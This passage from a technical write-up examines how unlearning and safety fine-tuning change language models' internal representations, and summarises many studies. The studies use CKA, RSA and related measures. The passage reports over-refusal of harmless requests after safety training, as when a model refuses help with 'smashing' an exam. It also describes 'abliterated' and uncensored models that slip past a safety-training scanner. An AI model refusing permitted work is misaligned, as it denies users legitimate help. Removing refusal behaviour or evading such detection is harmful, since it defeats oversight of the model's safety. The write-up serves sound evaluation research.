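The near band fails by a wide margin, and the same-domain band falls just below its limit. The same-domain result is weaker evidence than it looks, because three separate tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm up to 14% of the time when nothing is wrong. Correcting for three tests lowers the limit to about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the same-domain band just passes but the near band still fails.

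Checking more layers produces more false alarms. With 32 layers and three bands there are 96 scores, and about five would fall below their limits by chance. Checking only the main layers chosen in advance avoids most of these false alarms. Alternatively, the developer can adapt the method that Gröger and colleagues use for maxima, by finding the worst layer in each control edit and comparing the real edit's worst layer with those.

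A threshold applies only to the model, probe set, score and layer that produced it. In Cosma and Finke's experiments, differences between datasets accounted for 89% of the variance in a second measure, which needs no retrained model. They therefore treat it as a diagnostic for each dataset, not as a general test.

The threshold only identifies changes that are unusual for a harmless edit. To test whether it catches damage that matters, the developer also needs a harmful control. The developer could make one by training a copy of the base model on wrong answers about vaccines until its accuracy drops by the smallest unacceptable amount. If the near band's score then stays above the threshold, the check is too insensitive to rely on, and the developer needs more inputs or a different layer or score.

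### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) developed an early version of this approach in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity).

The specificity test compared copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. One measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), failed badly. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

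To test sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that vary least. At each stage, they trained a simple linear classifier on what remained to predict whether a film review was positive. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the average distance between models trained from two different random seeds.

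| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore failed to detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. This was partly because CKA emphasizes the directions that vary most, and partly because the threshold was based on models with different pretraining seeds. Such models differ far more than a model and its lightly edited copy, so the threshold allowed very large changes. A developer who used separately trained models as controls for a short unlearning run could make the same mistake.

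Ding and colleagues then made the test quantitative. They collected many networks, chose the most accurate as a reference, and checked whether networks further from it in structure also differed more in behaviour. Procrustes distance usually did well, though they did not test RSA. No measure beat chance on one set of networks, which differed in how well they handled unfamiliar data. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that little research has examined how structure relates to behaviour, and that no measure did best in every test it reviews. A developer can use the same method on a small scale by ranking the control and real edits by their loss of accuracy and checking whether the distance scores rank them similarly.

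### When structure changes but behaviour does not

A score can fall below every control even if the edit did no harm, because later layers may not use the part of the structure that changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved some of the images' hidden states in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered hidden states fell to nearly zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

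Moving a single point far enough can have a similar effect. According to their theorem, if the hidden state for one of $n$ inputs moves very far away and its original length was typical, CKA approaches roughly $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}/n$. With 500 inputs and an effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ of 50, CKA would be about 0.014, while Spearman RSA would stay above 0.99 because only 499 of the 124,750 distances involve that input. A very low CKA with a high Spearman RSA is therefore a reason to look for one or two outlying prompts and repeat the comparison without them.

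Davari and colleagues also retrained a network so that the CKA scores between its layers formed whatever pattern they chose, including a Christmas tree. In most cases, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. They trained for these patterns deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary edits change CKA in the same way. But in one altered network they inspected, training had moved the representations of many images from a single class in one direction, as they would expect from their theory.

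A change of scale in one direction can be equally harmless. If an edit halves the horizontal coordinate of the rectangle of four prompts and doubles the next layer's weights that read it, the output is unchanged. But Pearson RSA falls to 0.37 and CKA to 0.80, both lower than for the collapse, in which the model could no longer distinguish two questions. An edit can compensate in this way only if it also changes the layers that read the coordinate. RMU doesn't change any layers after the three it edits, so the later layers cannot adapt, though some directions may still have no effect on them.

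*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally, for a class of models that includes next-token language models, that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close while their hidden states remain different. Such a model compares the last hidden state with a vector for each possible token and gives the highest probability to the token whose vector fits best. The proof constructs two models that agree on the best token for every input but arrange the token vectors, and the corresponding hidden states, in a different order around the space. As the token vectors grow longer, both models become nearly certain of their first choice, so the difference between their output probabilities shrinks toward zero. The hidden states don't change, so they stay as different as before. No linear transformation,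 including a rotation, turns one arrangement into the other, so the distance matrices will generally differ too.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers separately and found large differences between the hidden states of classifiers that performed about equally well. Their proof shows that such pairs of models exist, but it doesn't show that editing a model produces them. A modified model starts from the base model's arrangement of hidden states, so it is much less likely to end up with a completely different one. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by this measure must have similar representations. Agreement on the most likely token is therefore weaker evidence of similar representations than agreement on all the probabilities.

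The layer that changes most isn't necessarily the one that matters most. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed and, separately, estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task. To confirm the estimates, they replaced the signals along the 400 most important connections with signals from corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The layers whose attention changed most were often not those with the most important connections, and Li and colleagues describe the relation as weak. They measured importance only for the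 fine-tuning task, so a layer that contributed little to translation may still have been essential for something else.

### Changes that still deserve investigation

A low score may still matter when the benchmarks look normal, because they may not cover any knowledge that was lost. A change is worth investigating if it exceeds the change in the matched controls and recurs across seeds, especially if it is concentrated in the near band or in a recognisable group of prompts. An even change across all bands is more likely to be a side effect of training in general, though it could also be widespread damage from the edit.

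Later layers can compensate for a stretched direction, but they cannot separate two hidden states that have become identical, unless the difference survives at another token position. The first pairs to inspect are therefore prompts whose hidden states used to be far apart and are now nearly identical. A change that persists through the remaining layers is also more worrying than one that disappears a few layers later.

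To test whether a change is only a stretch, the developer can fit a linear map from the modified model's hidden states to the base model's on half of the inputs, then check whether it restores the distances among the other half. The developer should first reduce both models' hidden states to a few dozen principal directions, because with 500 inputs and all 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can fit the first half perfectly whether or not the two models agree. If the map restores the distances, the information is still there in a linear form, though the later layers may no longer use it correctly. If it doesn't, real damage is more likely.

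Another warning sign is a change in components that a benign task depends on. When Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task, its performance on a very different task usually fell, and tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more important components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of this drop. A moderate change in such components may therefore matter more than a large change elsewhere.

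## What the comparison shows after unlearning

Nobody appears to have compared an unlearned language model's distance matrices with those of models given harmless control edits. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who made language models forget text and measured how much other ability they lost. They also compared the models' hidden states before and after unlearning, using several measures, including CKA. In some experiments, CKA stayed high even though the model had lost nearly all its accuracy on text it should have kept.

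### One request or a hundred

The main experiments used two models. Yi-6B had to forget abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub, and Qwen-2.5-7B had to forget a collection of maths problems. Xu and colleagues tried six methods:

- gradient ascent alone
- gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set
- gradient ascent plus a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on the retain set
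- NPO alone
- NPO plus the same penalty
- training on the forget set with random labels

Some runs had a single request to forget. Others had up to 100 in a row, each applied to the model that resulted from the previous one.

After each run, Xu and colleagues briefly retrained the modified model, usually on the forget set, and tested it again. This helps show whether the collateral damage erased knowledge or only made it unusable. The retraining data did not include the retain set, so if accuracy on the retain set recovered, the model must still have held most of that knowledge.

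Even one unlearning request lowered accuracy on the retain set. With gradient ascent alone, Yi-6B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to between 49.5% and 54.0%, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The paper's text gives the typical loss as 2–5%, which fits the results for NPO and random labels better. CKA between the base and modified models, measured on forget inputs, was still nearly 1 at every layer.

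After 100 requests, most methods did much more damage. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy on the retain set, which was 65.5% before unlearning:

| Method | Learning rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | After retraining | Learning rate $3\times10^{-5}$ | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.2% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 3.1% | 65.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
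| Gradient ascent, penalty on retain set | 6.2% | 64.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| NPO | 52.3% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
| NPO, penalty on retain set | 64.3% | 65.6% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Training on the retain set during gradient ascent did not always prevent damage. The model lost nothing at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ but almost everything at $5\times10^{-6}$.

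Plain gradient ascent also damaged abilities far from the forget set. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, Yi-6B fell from 73.1% to about 19% at both learning rates in the table, which is no better than guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 39.6% to zero at both. The two models therefore had nearly the same scores before retraining. Retraining brought the model with the lower learning rate back to 70.2% on CommonsenseQA and 39.9% on GSM8K, but the other stayed at 19.7% and zero.

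### Only CKA compares inputs with one another

Xu and colleagues used four kinds of measure to look inside the models, but only CKA depends on pairwise structure. Their summary number, the mean PCA distance, tracks the average hidden state. If $\bar h_l$ and $\bar h'_l$ are the average hidden states at layer $l$ in the base and modified models, and $P_l$ projects a vector onto the two directions in which the base model's hidden states vary most, then

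$$\text{mean PCA distance}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert P_l(\bar h'_l-\bar h_l)\rVert,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. This is a kind of same-input drift, averaged over the inputs before taking its length. In the earlier example, where two of the four prompts swap places, the average stays where it was and the mean PCA distance is zero. If an edit instead moves all four prompts 100 units in the same direction, the mean PCA distance is 100, although no distance between prompts has changed.

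PCA similarity compares the single direction of greatest variation in the two models. It can't detect the swap either, because the same four positions are still occupied. The fourth measure, Fisher information, describes how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions and doesn't use distances between hidden states.

Here are the results for 100 requests with plain gradient ascent on Yi-6B. The distances are for retain inputs and are averages over four random seeds:

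| Learning rate | Retain accuracy | After retraining | Mean PCA distance | After retraining | CKA on forget inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 14.4% | 65.2% | 6.9 | 1.6 | High |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 6.2% | 65.0% | 8.8 | 1.1 | High |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 1.8% | 121 | 95 | Near zero in most layers |

The 95% confidence interval for the distance runs from 0.5 to 17 at the middle learning rate and from 60 to 183 at the highest, so the difference in distance between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

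For this check, CKA on retain inputs matters more than CKA on forget inputs. Xu and colleagues plot the retain-input results in their appendix without giving numbers. They report that these results led to conclusions similar to those from forget inputs, and that representations of forget, retain and unrelated inputs all drifted in similar ways when the damage was recoverable. The evidence that CKA stays high through a recoverable collapse is therefore weaker for benign inputs than for forget inputs.

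### Deep damage and shallow damage

A developer who looked only at CKA would probably have approved the model trained at $5\times10^{-6}$, even though it had lost nine tenths of its accuracy on the retain set. CKA did separate this model from the one that brief retraining could not repair. In these experiments, CKA was better at distinguishing deep from shallow damage than at detecting damage.

The comparison is still useful when accuracy has already fallen. A high CKA would suggest that the knowledge is mostly intact and that a short training run might restore access to it, while a low CKA would be a reason to return to the base model. A run at $6\times10^{-6}$ gives some support for the first reading. Its accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to zero, but retraining on unrelated text brought it back to 65.7%. Much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, because unrelated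 text could hardly have retaught the model the forgotten abstracts and code.

Xu and colleagues argue that CKA missed the collapse because this kind of damage can lie mostly near the output. The choice of score may also have contributed. The average hidden state had moved, which CKA can't detect, and CKA can also miss changes in the weaker directions. Xu and colleagues also used the ordinary formula, which is biased towards 1.

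RSA and neighbour overlap would avoid the bias and might have detected changes in the weaker directions. Neither would detect a shift shared by all hidden states, because it doesn't change the pairwise structure, so it makes sense to also report how far the average hidden state has moved.

The near-zero CKA at the highest learning rate is harder to dismiss because the bias raises scores. Widespread disruption is the more likely cause, since accuracy was also zero and retraining failed, although a few extreme hidden states could produce a very low CKA by themselves.

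The number of requests mattered as well as the learning rate. On Qwen-2.5-7B, gradient ascent at $5\times10^{-6}$ cut GSM8K accuracy from 80.1% to zero after either 6 or 100 requests. Retraining restored it to 77.8% after 6 requests but left it at zero after 100. This is weaker evidence about collateral damage, because the forget set was made of maths problems and there was no clear retain set. On Yi-6B's forgetting task, though, the collapse in Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B was also recoverable at a low learning rate and lasting at a high one.

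### The same drift can mean different things

Mean PCA distance predicted recovery well when only the learning rate changed. It would be tempting to turn it into a general threshold, but the results for other models show why that would fail:

| Model and method | Learning rate | Mean PCA distance on retain inputs | Retain accuracy | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 25.3 | 60.3% | 62.0% |
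| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1.6 | 0.2% | 59.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 1.3 | 21.6% | 24.8% |

Under gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B's hidden states moved about 16 times as far as Llama-3-8B-Instruct's, yet Qwen kept nearly all its accuracy while Llama lost all of it. Hidden states differ in length from model to model, so a distance of 25 may be small in one model and large in another. Even within Llama, the NPO run had a slightly smaller distance than the gradient-ascent run but recovered far less. A threshold therefore has to be set using controls on the same model, and it may not apply to other unlearning methods.

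### Changes in the middle of the network and near the output

The layers in which the structure changes depend on the unlearning method. Methods that train on the model's answers seem to leave the structure of most layers intact, at least when there is little to forget. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about TOFU's 200 invented authors in English, Chinese, German, Russian or Turkish, then made them forget 1% of the authors. Their main method trained the models to prefer answers such as "I don't know" to the correct ones. They also tried gradient ascent and NPO, but not RMU.

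Xiang and colleagues asked Qwen the same question in two languages and measured the cosine similarity between the two hidden states to see what had changed inside the model. Comparing this similarity before and after unlearning is a small version of the check, because it tracks one entry in the model's table of pairwise similarities. The similarities barely changed in the early and middle layers and diverged only in the later ones.

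Xiang and colleagues also report an "average pairwise distance", but this is the distance between one question's hidden states in two models, which is same-input drift. It was small in the early and middle layers and grew sharply near the output. The distance between the two models' average hidden states, on the other hand, stayed roughly constant from layer to layer for most languages. They explain this by splitting the movement of each question $i$ into a shared part $g$ and an individual part $\varepsilon_i$:

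$$\delta_i=g+\varepsilon_i.$$

The shared part does not change the distances between questions, so a distance matrix reflects only the individual parts, which grew towards the output. Chinese was an exception, since its average hidden state moved much more between about layers 8 and 18.

These measurements all used questions about the forgotten authors, so they don't directly show what happened to benign inputs. The scores for the remaining authors give some idea of where the damage occurred. In the language in which Qwen had learned the facts, its score fell by 6 to 11 points out of 100 when Xiang and colleagues unlearned in that language, but by only 1 or 2 points when they unlearned in a different one. The near band should therefore include prompts in the language of the forget set and, for a multilingual model, some in other languages too.

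Similar evidence comes from models that handle both pictures and text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) compared base and unlearned models using debiased CKA on 100 inputs each of harmful text, harmful pictures, safe text and safe pictures. CKA stayed near 1 through the early and middle layers and dropped in the final ones, most sharply for harmful inputs of the kind used in unlearning. But in one model, LLaVA, unlearning with text cut the success rate of harmful picture prompts from 86% to 1% while CKA for the pictures was still 0.95. Because the CKA was debiased, bias alone can't explain why it stayed so high despite such a large change in behaviour.

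### What RMU does to the distances

RMU pushes the hidden states of forget inputs towards a random target at a chosen layer, so its effects should begin earlier in the network. In Zephyr-7B, that layer is usually layer 7 of 32. Huu-Tien and colleagues model a successful edit as

$$h'_i=c\,\mathbf{u}+\epsilon_i,$$

where $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the target and $\epsilon_i$ is a small random error. The distance between two forget inputs is then $\lVert\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j\rVert$, which has nothing to do with their meaning. Within the forget set, we would expect the average distance to shrink and RSA to fall towards zero. If a developer includes some forget inputs as a test of the method, this is the pattern to look for from the chosen layer onward.

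The layers above may preserve this loss of detail. Huu-Tien and colleagues added a fixed disturbance to the average hidden state of the forget inputs and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. In the base models, deeper layers were less sensitive to the disturbance. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, the layer just above the target layer was the least sensitive. Small differences between forget inputs may therefore have little effect on later layers. The size of the effect also depends on which layer RMU targets. In middle and late layers, hidden states often have a larger norm than the target vector, and RMU's forget loss then fails to converge.

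For benign inputs, the danger is that RMU pulls some of them part of the way towards the same target. Suppose that every input in the near band moves a fraction $t$ of the way:

$$h'_i=(1-t)\,h_i+t\,c\,\mathbf{u}.$$

All distances within the band are then multiplied by $1-t$. With $t=0.3$, they fall to 70% of their old values, but RSA within the band is still exactly 1. The ratio of average distances and the distances between this band and the others would both show the change. This case is hypothetical, because no published study seems to have measured pairwise structure on benign inputs after RMU.

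Correlation distance could hide much of the pull towards RMU's target $\mathbf{u}$, so centred cosine distance is a safer choice. RMU draws each number in $\mathbf{u}$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so they are all positive. Correlation distance subtracts the average of a vector's own numbers, which removes about three quarters of the target's squared length.

Xu and colleagues do give some figures for RMU on benign text. They ran it on Yi-6B's forgetting task with repeated requests, along with UNDIAL and two other methods: AltPO, which rewards alternative answers while penalising the forgotten ones, and PDU, which treats keeping the retained knowledge as a constraint. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the results were:

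| Method | Mean PCA distance, forget inputs | Mean PCA distance, retain inputs | Ratio | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 11.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 6.2% |
| RMU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 38.5% |
| UNDIAL | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 49.2% |
| AltPO | 12.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 43.1% |
| PDU | 15.9 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 35.8% |

RMU moved forget inputs about as far as gradient ascent did but moved retain inputs less than half as far. The three output-focused methods below it were about equally selective, so methods that don't act on a middle layer can also limit the disturbance. RMU still caused a large loss of accuracy despite its selectivity. These distances measure only how far the average hidden state moved, so they can't show whether the benign inputs also moved relative to one another.

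### Distance from the forgotten subject

The studies discussed so far compare a model before and after an edit. Wybitul and colleagues instead tested whether distances inside the base model affect how much damage the edit will do. They trained six models to separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. The most separated models lost about four times less performance on the other subjects under two of the three unlearning methods.

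To measure separation, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each pair of domains, averaged each text's final-layer hidden states over its tokens, and scaled the results to length 1. They then compared the two clouds of points with three measures, all of which showed biology moving further from the other subjects as the special training increased. One of these, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), needs nothing but distances. For forget inputs $A$ and benign inputs $B$, it is

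$$\text{MMD}^2=\bar k_{AA}+\bar k_{BB}-2\,\bar k_{AB},\qquad k_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is a Euclidean distance, $\sigma$ sets the scale, and each $\bar k$ is an average over pairs of different inputs from the groups named. (Wybitul and colleagues add up the results for five values of $\sigma$.) With $\sigma=3$, the cooking and chemistry prompts in the earlier rectangle score 0.55. If the two subjects were twice as far apart, they would score 1.17.

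A developer can compute MMD from the base model's distance matrix, as long as the probe set includes some forget inputs. Bands with a low MMD need the closest examination after unlearning. However, the experiment compared different models and did not test how well MMD ranks subjects within one model.

The results for neighbouring subjects are especially relevant to the near band. Wybitul and colleagues held out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so none of the unlearning methods trained on them. Unlearning did more damage on these articles than on the retain set. The special training had separated these subjects from biology only about two thirds as much as it had separated the other subjects.

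Greater separation protected these neighbours under weighted gradient ascent, where the damage was again about four times lower in the most separated models. The method that pushes the weights away from their old values showed the same order, but the differences were within the margin of error. RMU showed no clear order, even though the retain set had benefited. It did the least damage of the three, so the differences may have been too small to measure. A good result on the retain set does not show that neighbouring subjects are safe, so the near band needs its own test.

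### Image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has also found that some edits barely change the hidden states while others ruin them. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) made classifiers with three network designs forget 100 to 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million pictures. They compared each unlearned classifier with the original and with one trained from scratch on the remaining classes.

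They measured accuracy on forgotten and retained classes to see whether the unlearned classifier behaved like the retrained one. They also used CKA to compare the two classifiers' internal features, and a nearest-neighbour test on other image datasets to check whether those features were still useful for new tasks. The nearest-neighbour test comes closest to measuring collateral damage, because the developers would want the classifier to remain useful beyond the images in its training set.

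Kim and colleagues found that current methods either severely damaged the quality of the features or changed little beyond the final classification layer, even though several looked successful by accuracy. When they removed 100 random classes from one network, every unlearned version was more similar to the original than to the retrained classifier, and the methods ranked differently by CKA than by accuracy. Some similarity to the original is expected because unlearning starts from the original's weights and retraining does not, so CKA alone can't show how much of the forgotten information remains.

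These studies also interpret the same score in opposite ways. *Erase at the Core* (2026), which also works with ImageNet classifiers, treats a lower CKA with the original model as a sign of stronger forgetting. That makes sense for images the model should forget, but on benign inputs a lower score is a warning. *POUR* avoids this confusion by computing CKA separately on the forget and retain sets and comparing the unlearned model with both the original and a retrained model. For a language model, the check on benign inputs is equivalent to *POUR*'s retain-set comparison with the original. If a developer mixed forget inputs into that check, successful forgetting could look like collateral damage.

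## What the comparison shows after safety fine-tuning

Like unlearning, safety fine-tuning should leave the distances among benign inputs largely unchanged. But it can also legitimately rearrange hidden states, because the model must learn to distinguish requests it should refuse from similar ones it should answer. If a probe set contains both kinds of request, a low score may reflect successful training rather than damage. No published study of safety training seems to report how the individual distances between benign inputs changed. Most of the evidence is about the separation between harmful and benign inputs, or comes from other methods of tracking hidden states through training.

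### The separation that safety training should create

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) measured this separation in Qwen-7B by computing the Bhattacharyya distance between two groups of hidden states, one from safe prompts and one from harmful prompts, using the final token's last hidden state for each prompt. This distance is zero when the two groups have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. It was larger in every version with alignment training than in the base model.

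There is also a theoretical reason to expect this separation. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) proves that, for a suitable training loss, an optimally trained model's response probabilities are enough to classify every prompt correctly as safe or harmful. Training data that pair harmful prompts with refusals and safe prompts with helpful answers produce a stronger separation than data consisting of preferences between answers. The theorem is about output probabilities, so it makes a separation between hidden states plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

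Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a Google scanner that uses the separation to test whether a downloaded model still has its safety training. Its main test uses 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as one about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse. At a layer 40% to 80% of the way through the model, the scanner finds the direction from the average benign hidden state to the average harmful one. It then projects every prompt onto this direction and computes

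$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{benign}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{harmful}}^2+s_{\text{benign}}^2)/2}},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. A score above 3.5 is a pass, and a score below 2 is critical.

Messenger scanned 14 models and counted how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. Seven of them show the range of results. "Abliterated" models are ones whose makers have tried to remove the direction associated with refusal:

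| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning | 0.69 | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45 | 97% |

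To validate the thresholds, Messenger recalculated them from 13 models at a time and classified the one left out. This gave the right category for 10 of the 14 models (71%). The four errors were the last four models in the table, but two of those ratings were arguably justified. The scanner rated Mistral as critical despite its instruction tuning, and Mistral did comply with almost everything. It also rated the abliterated Llama as critical, although that model was labeled only as a warning. The scanner did fail on the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol, which it passed even though both complied with nearly every harmful request.

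A high separation therefore shows that a model's hidden states still differ between harmful and benign prompts, but the model may not act on the difference. *DataShield* (2026) similarly found that models fine-tuned on harmless data became more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though harmful and benign prompts were still clearly separable.

The scanner can also compare the separating direction with the one in a trusted copy of the model. Messenger says this second test detects the abliterated Gemma, but the evidence is borderline. The cosine similarity was 0.83 at the layer the scanner normally uses, just above the stated limit of 0.8, and fell to 0.70 only at some other layers. DarkIdol's direction had hardly changed, so neither test detects it.

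The scores are uncertain because 16 pairs is a small sample. The 95% confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4, and four of the six instruction-tuned models that passed would fall below 3.5 at the lower end of their intervals. The scanner also uses the same prompts to choose the direction and to measure the separation, which inflates the result. Two groups of 16 prompts drawn at random from a single distribution would appear about $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}/8}$ apart, or 2.5 for an effective dimension of 50. Matching the wording within each pair should reduce this inflation.

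The bigger problem for detecting collateral damage is that the score measures almost nothing about the benign prompts. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1 and their averages are 4 apart, for a score of 4. If all the benign prompts then collapsed onto a single point, the denominator would fall to 0.71 and the score would rise to 5.7. The higher score would make the safety training look better, even though the model could no longer tell a question about eggs from one about vaccines.

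### Four models followed through fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed hidden states through training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini-3.8B and Mistral-7B on the preferred answers in a public dataset of human judgements, with separate runs for each model on helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture. All runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Phi-3 already had instruction tuning, while the other three were base models with pretraining only.

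At each checkpoint, Malhotra and colleagues took the last token's hidden state at five layers for three sets of 250 prompts. They applied persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops appear as a distance threshold rises. To measure the speed of change, they computed how far each checkpoint's record of loops had to shift to match the next one's.

Most of the change came early. Runs lasted 300 or 400 steps. In checkpoints saved every five steps, change was fastest at around step 20 in Gemma and between steps 5 and 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the first third of the checkpoints contained more of the total change than expected if their order were random.

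The helpful runs are a useful comparison because they had the same settings as the harmless runs but a different purpose. In three models, Malhotra and colleagues repeated the early part of each run with three random seeds and found no statistically significant difference among the three kinds of training data ($p$ between 0.92 and 0.998). The early burst therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, not from safety data. Without a harmless control edit, a developer could mistake it for an effect of the safety data.

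By the end of training, the three kinds of data differed in how far they had moved the summary measures. Harmless data had generally moved them furthest, though all three had moved them in much the same direction. This result is less certain than the one for the early burst because it comes from a single full run for each kind of data.

Malhotra and colleagues did not link any of these changes to lost ability. They tracked refusals, response lengths and changes in next-token probabilities, but ran no benchmark of knowledge or reasoning. Refusals of harmful prompts stayed near 2–3% in the three models without instruction tuning and rose to 8–40% in Phi-3. The main results come from harmful prompts, although the probe set also included benign ones.

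In one of Malhotra and colleagues' control measurements, the mean pairwise distance stopped changing soon after the initial burst, while the record of loops kept changing. The arrangement of the points may therefore have kept shifting after their overall spread settled, which a score based on a ratio of average distances would miss. RSA might detect such a shift, but they did not compute it. Some of the later change in the loops may be noise, since a random cloud of the same size produces about 238 loops.

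### Repetitive refusals and a crowded direction

Safety fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused to help when asked "How can I smash my exam next week?" In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that such refusals are partly caused by repetitive training data. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of the two-token sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Many of the answers reused phrases such as "I'm sorry, but".

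Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. They analysed the results with a tool they call FlowLens, which pools the last-token hidden states from all layers and finds the principal directions of variation. They compared the third of these directions in each model with the same direction in the model trained on no safety data. They also measured refusals of benign prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous:

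| Share of safety data | Cosine similarity of the direction | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 mixtures tested, the two measures correlate at −0.94. But both depend on the share of safety data, so the correlation doesn't show that the change in structure caused the refusals. Even without any safety data, the model refused 63% of the benign prompts, so much of the problem must have another source.

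Liu and colleagues explain the pattern as the result of safety data concentrating the variance of the hidden states in a few directions. The table doesn't test this directly, because a principal direction can turn without gaining variance. If variance did become concentrated, though, it would clearly affect a distance matrix. The average squared distance between two inputs is twice the total variance, so a direction with half the variance contributes half of the average squared distance.

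Suppose that the hidden states vary equally in 50 directions. An edit then stretches one direction until it has half the total variance, while the other 49 share the rest equally. The effective dimension falls from 50 to

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{0.5^2+49\times(0.5/49)^2}\approx3.9.$$

If the coordinates are roughly normal, the standard deviation of the squared distances is about $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$ times their average. It would therefore rise from 20% to 71% of the average, and Pearson RSA on squared distances would be only about 0.28. If the stretched direction reflected how dangerous a prompt sounds, the question about smashing an exam might move towards questions about smashing windows and away from questions about revision. A linear map could still undo the stretch, so an RSA of 0.28 would not prove that the model had lost knowledge.

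To reduce false refusals, Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that acts on the middle layers. Scores on XSTest, where higher is better, rose from 51% to 86% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 56% to 89% for Llama-3.1-8B. General ability barely changed. MMLU accuracy stayed at 42% for the smaller model and fell from 66% to 65% for the larger one.

It is unclear why the new term worked. The abstract describes it as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the formula in the paper amounts to

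$$\text{added loss}=-\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d},$$

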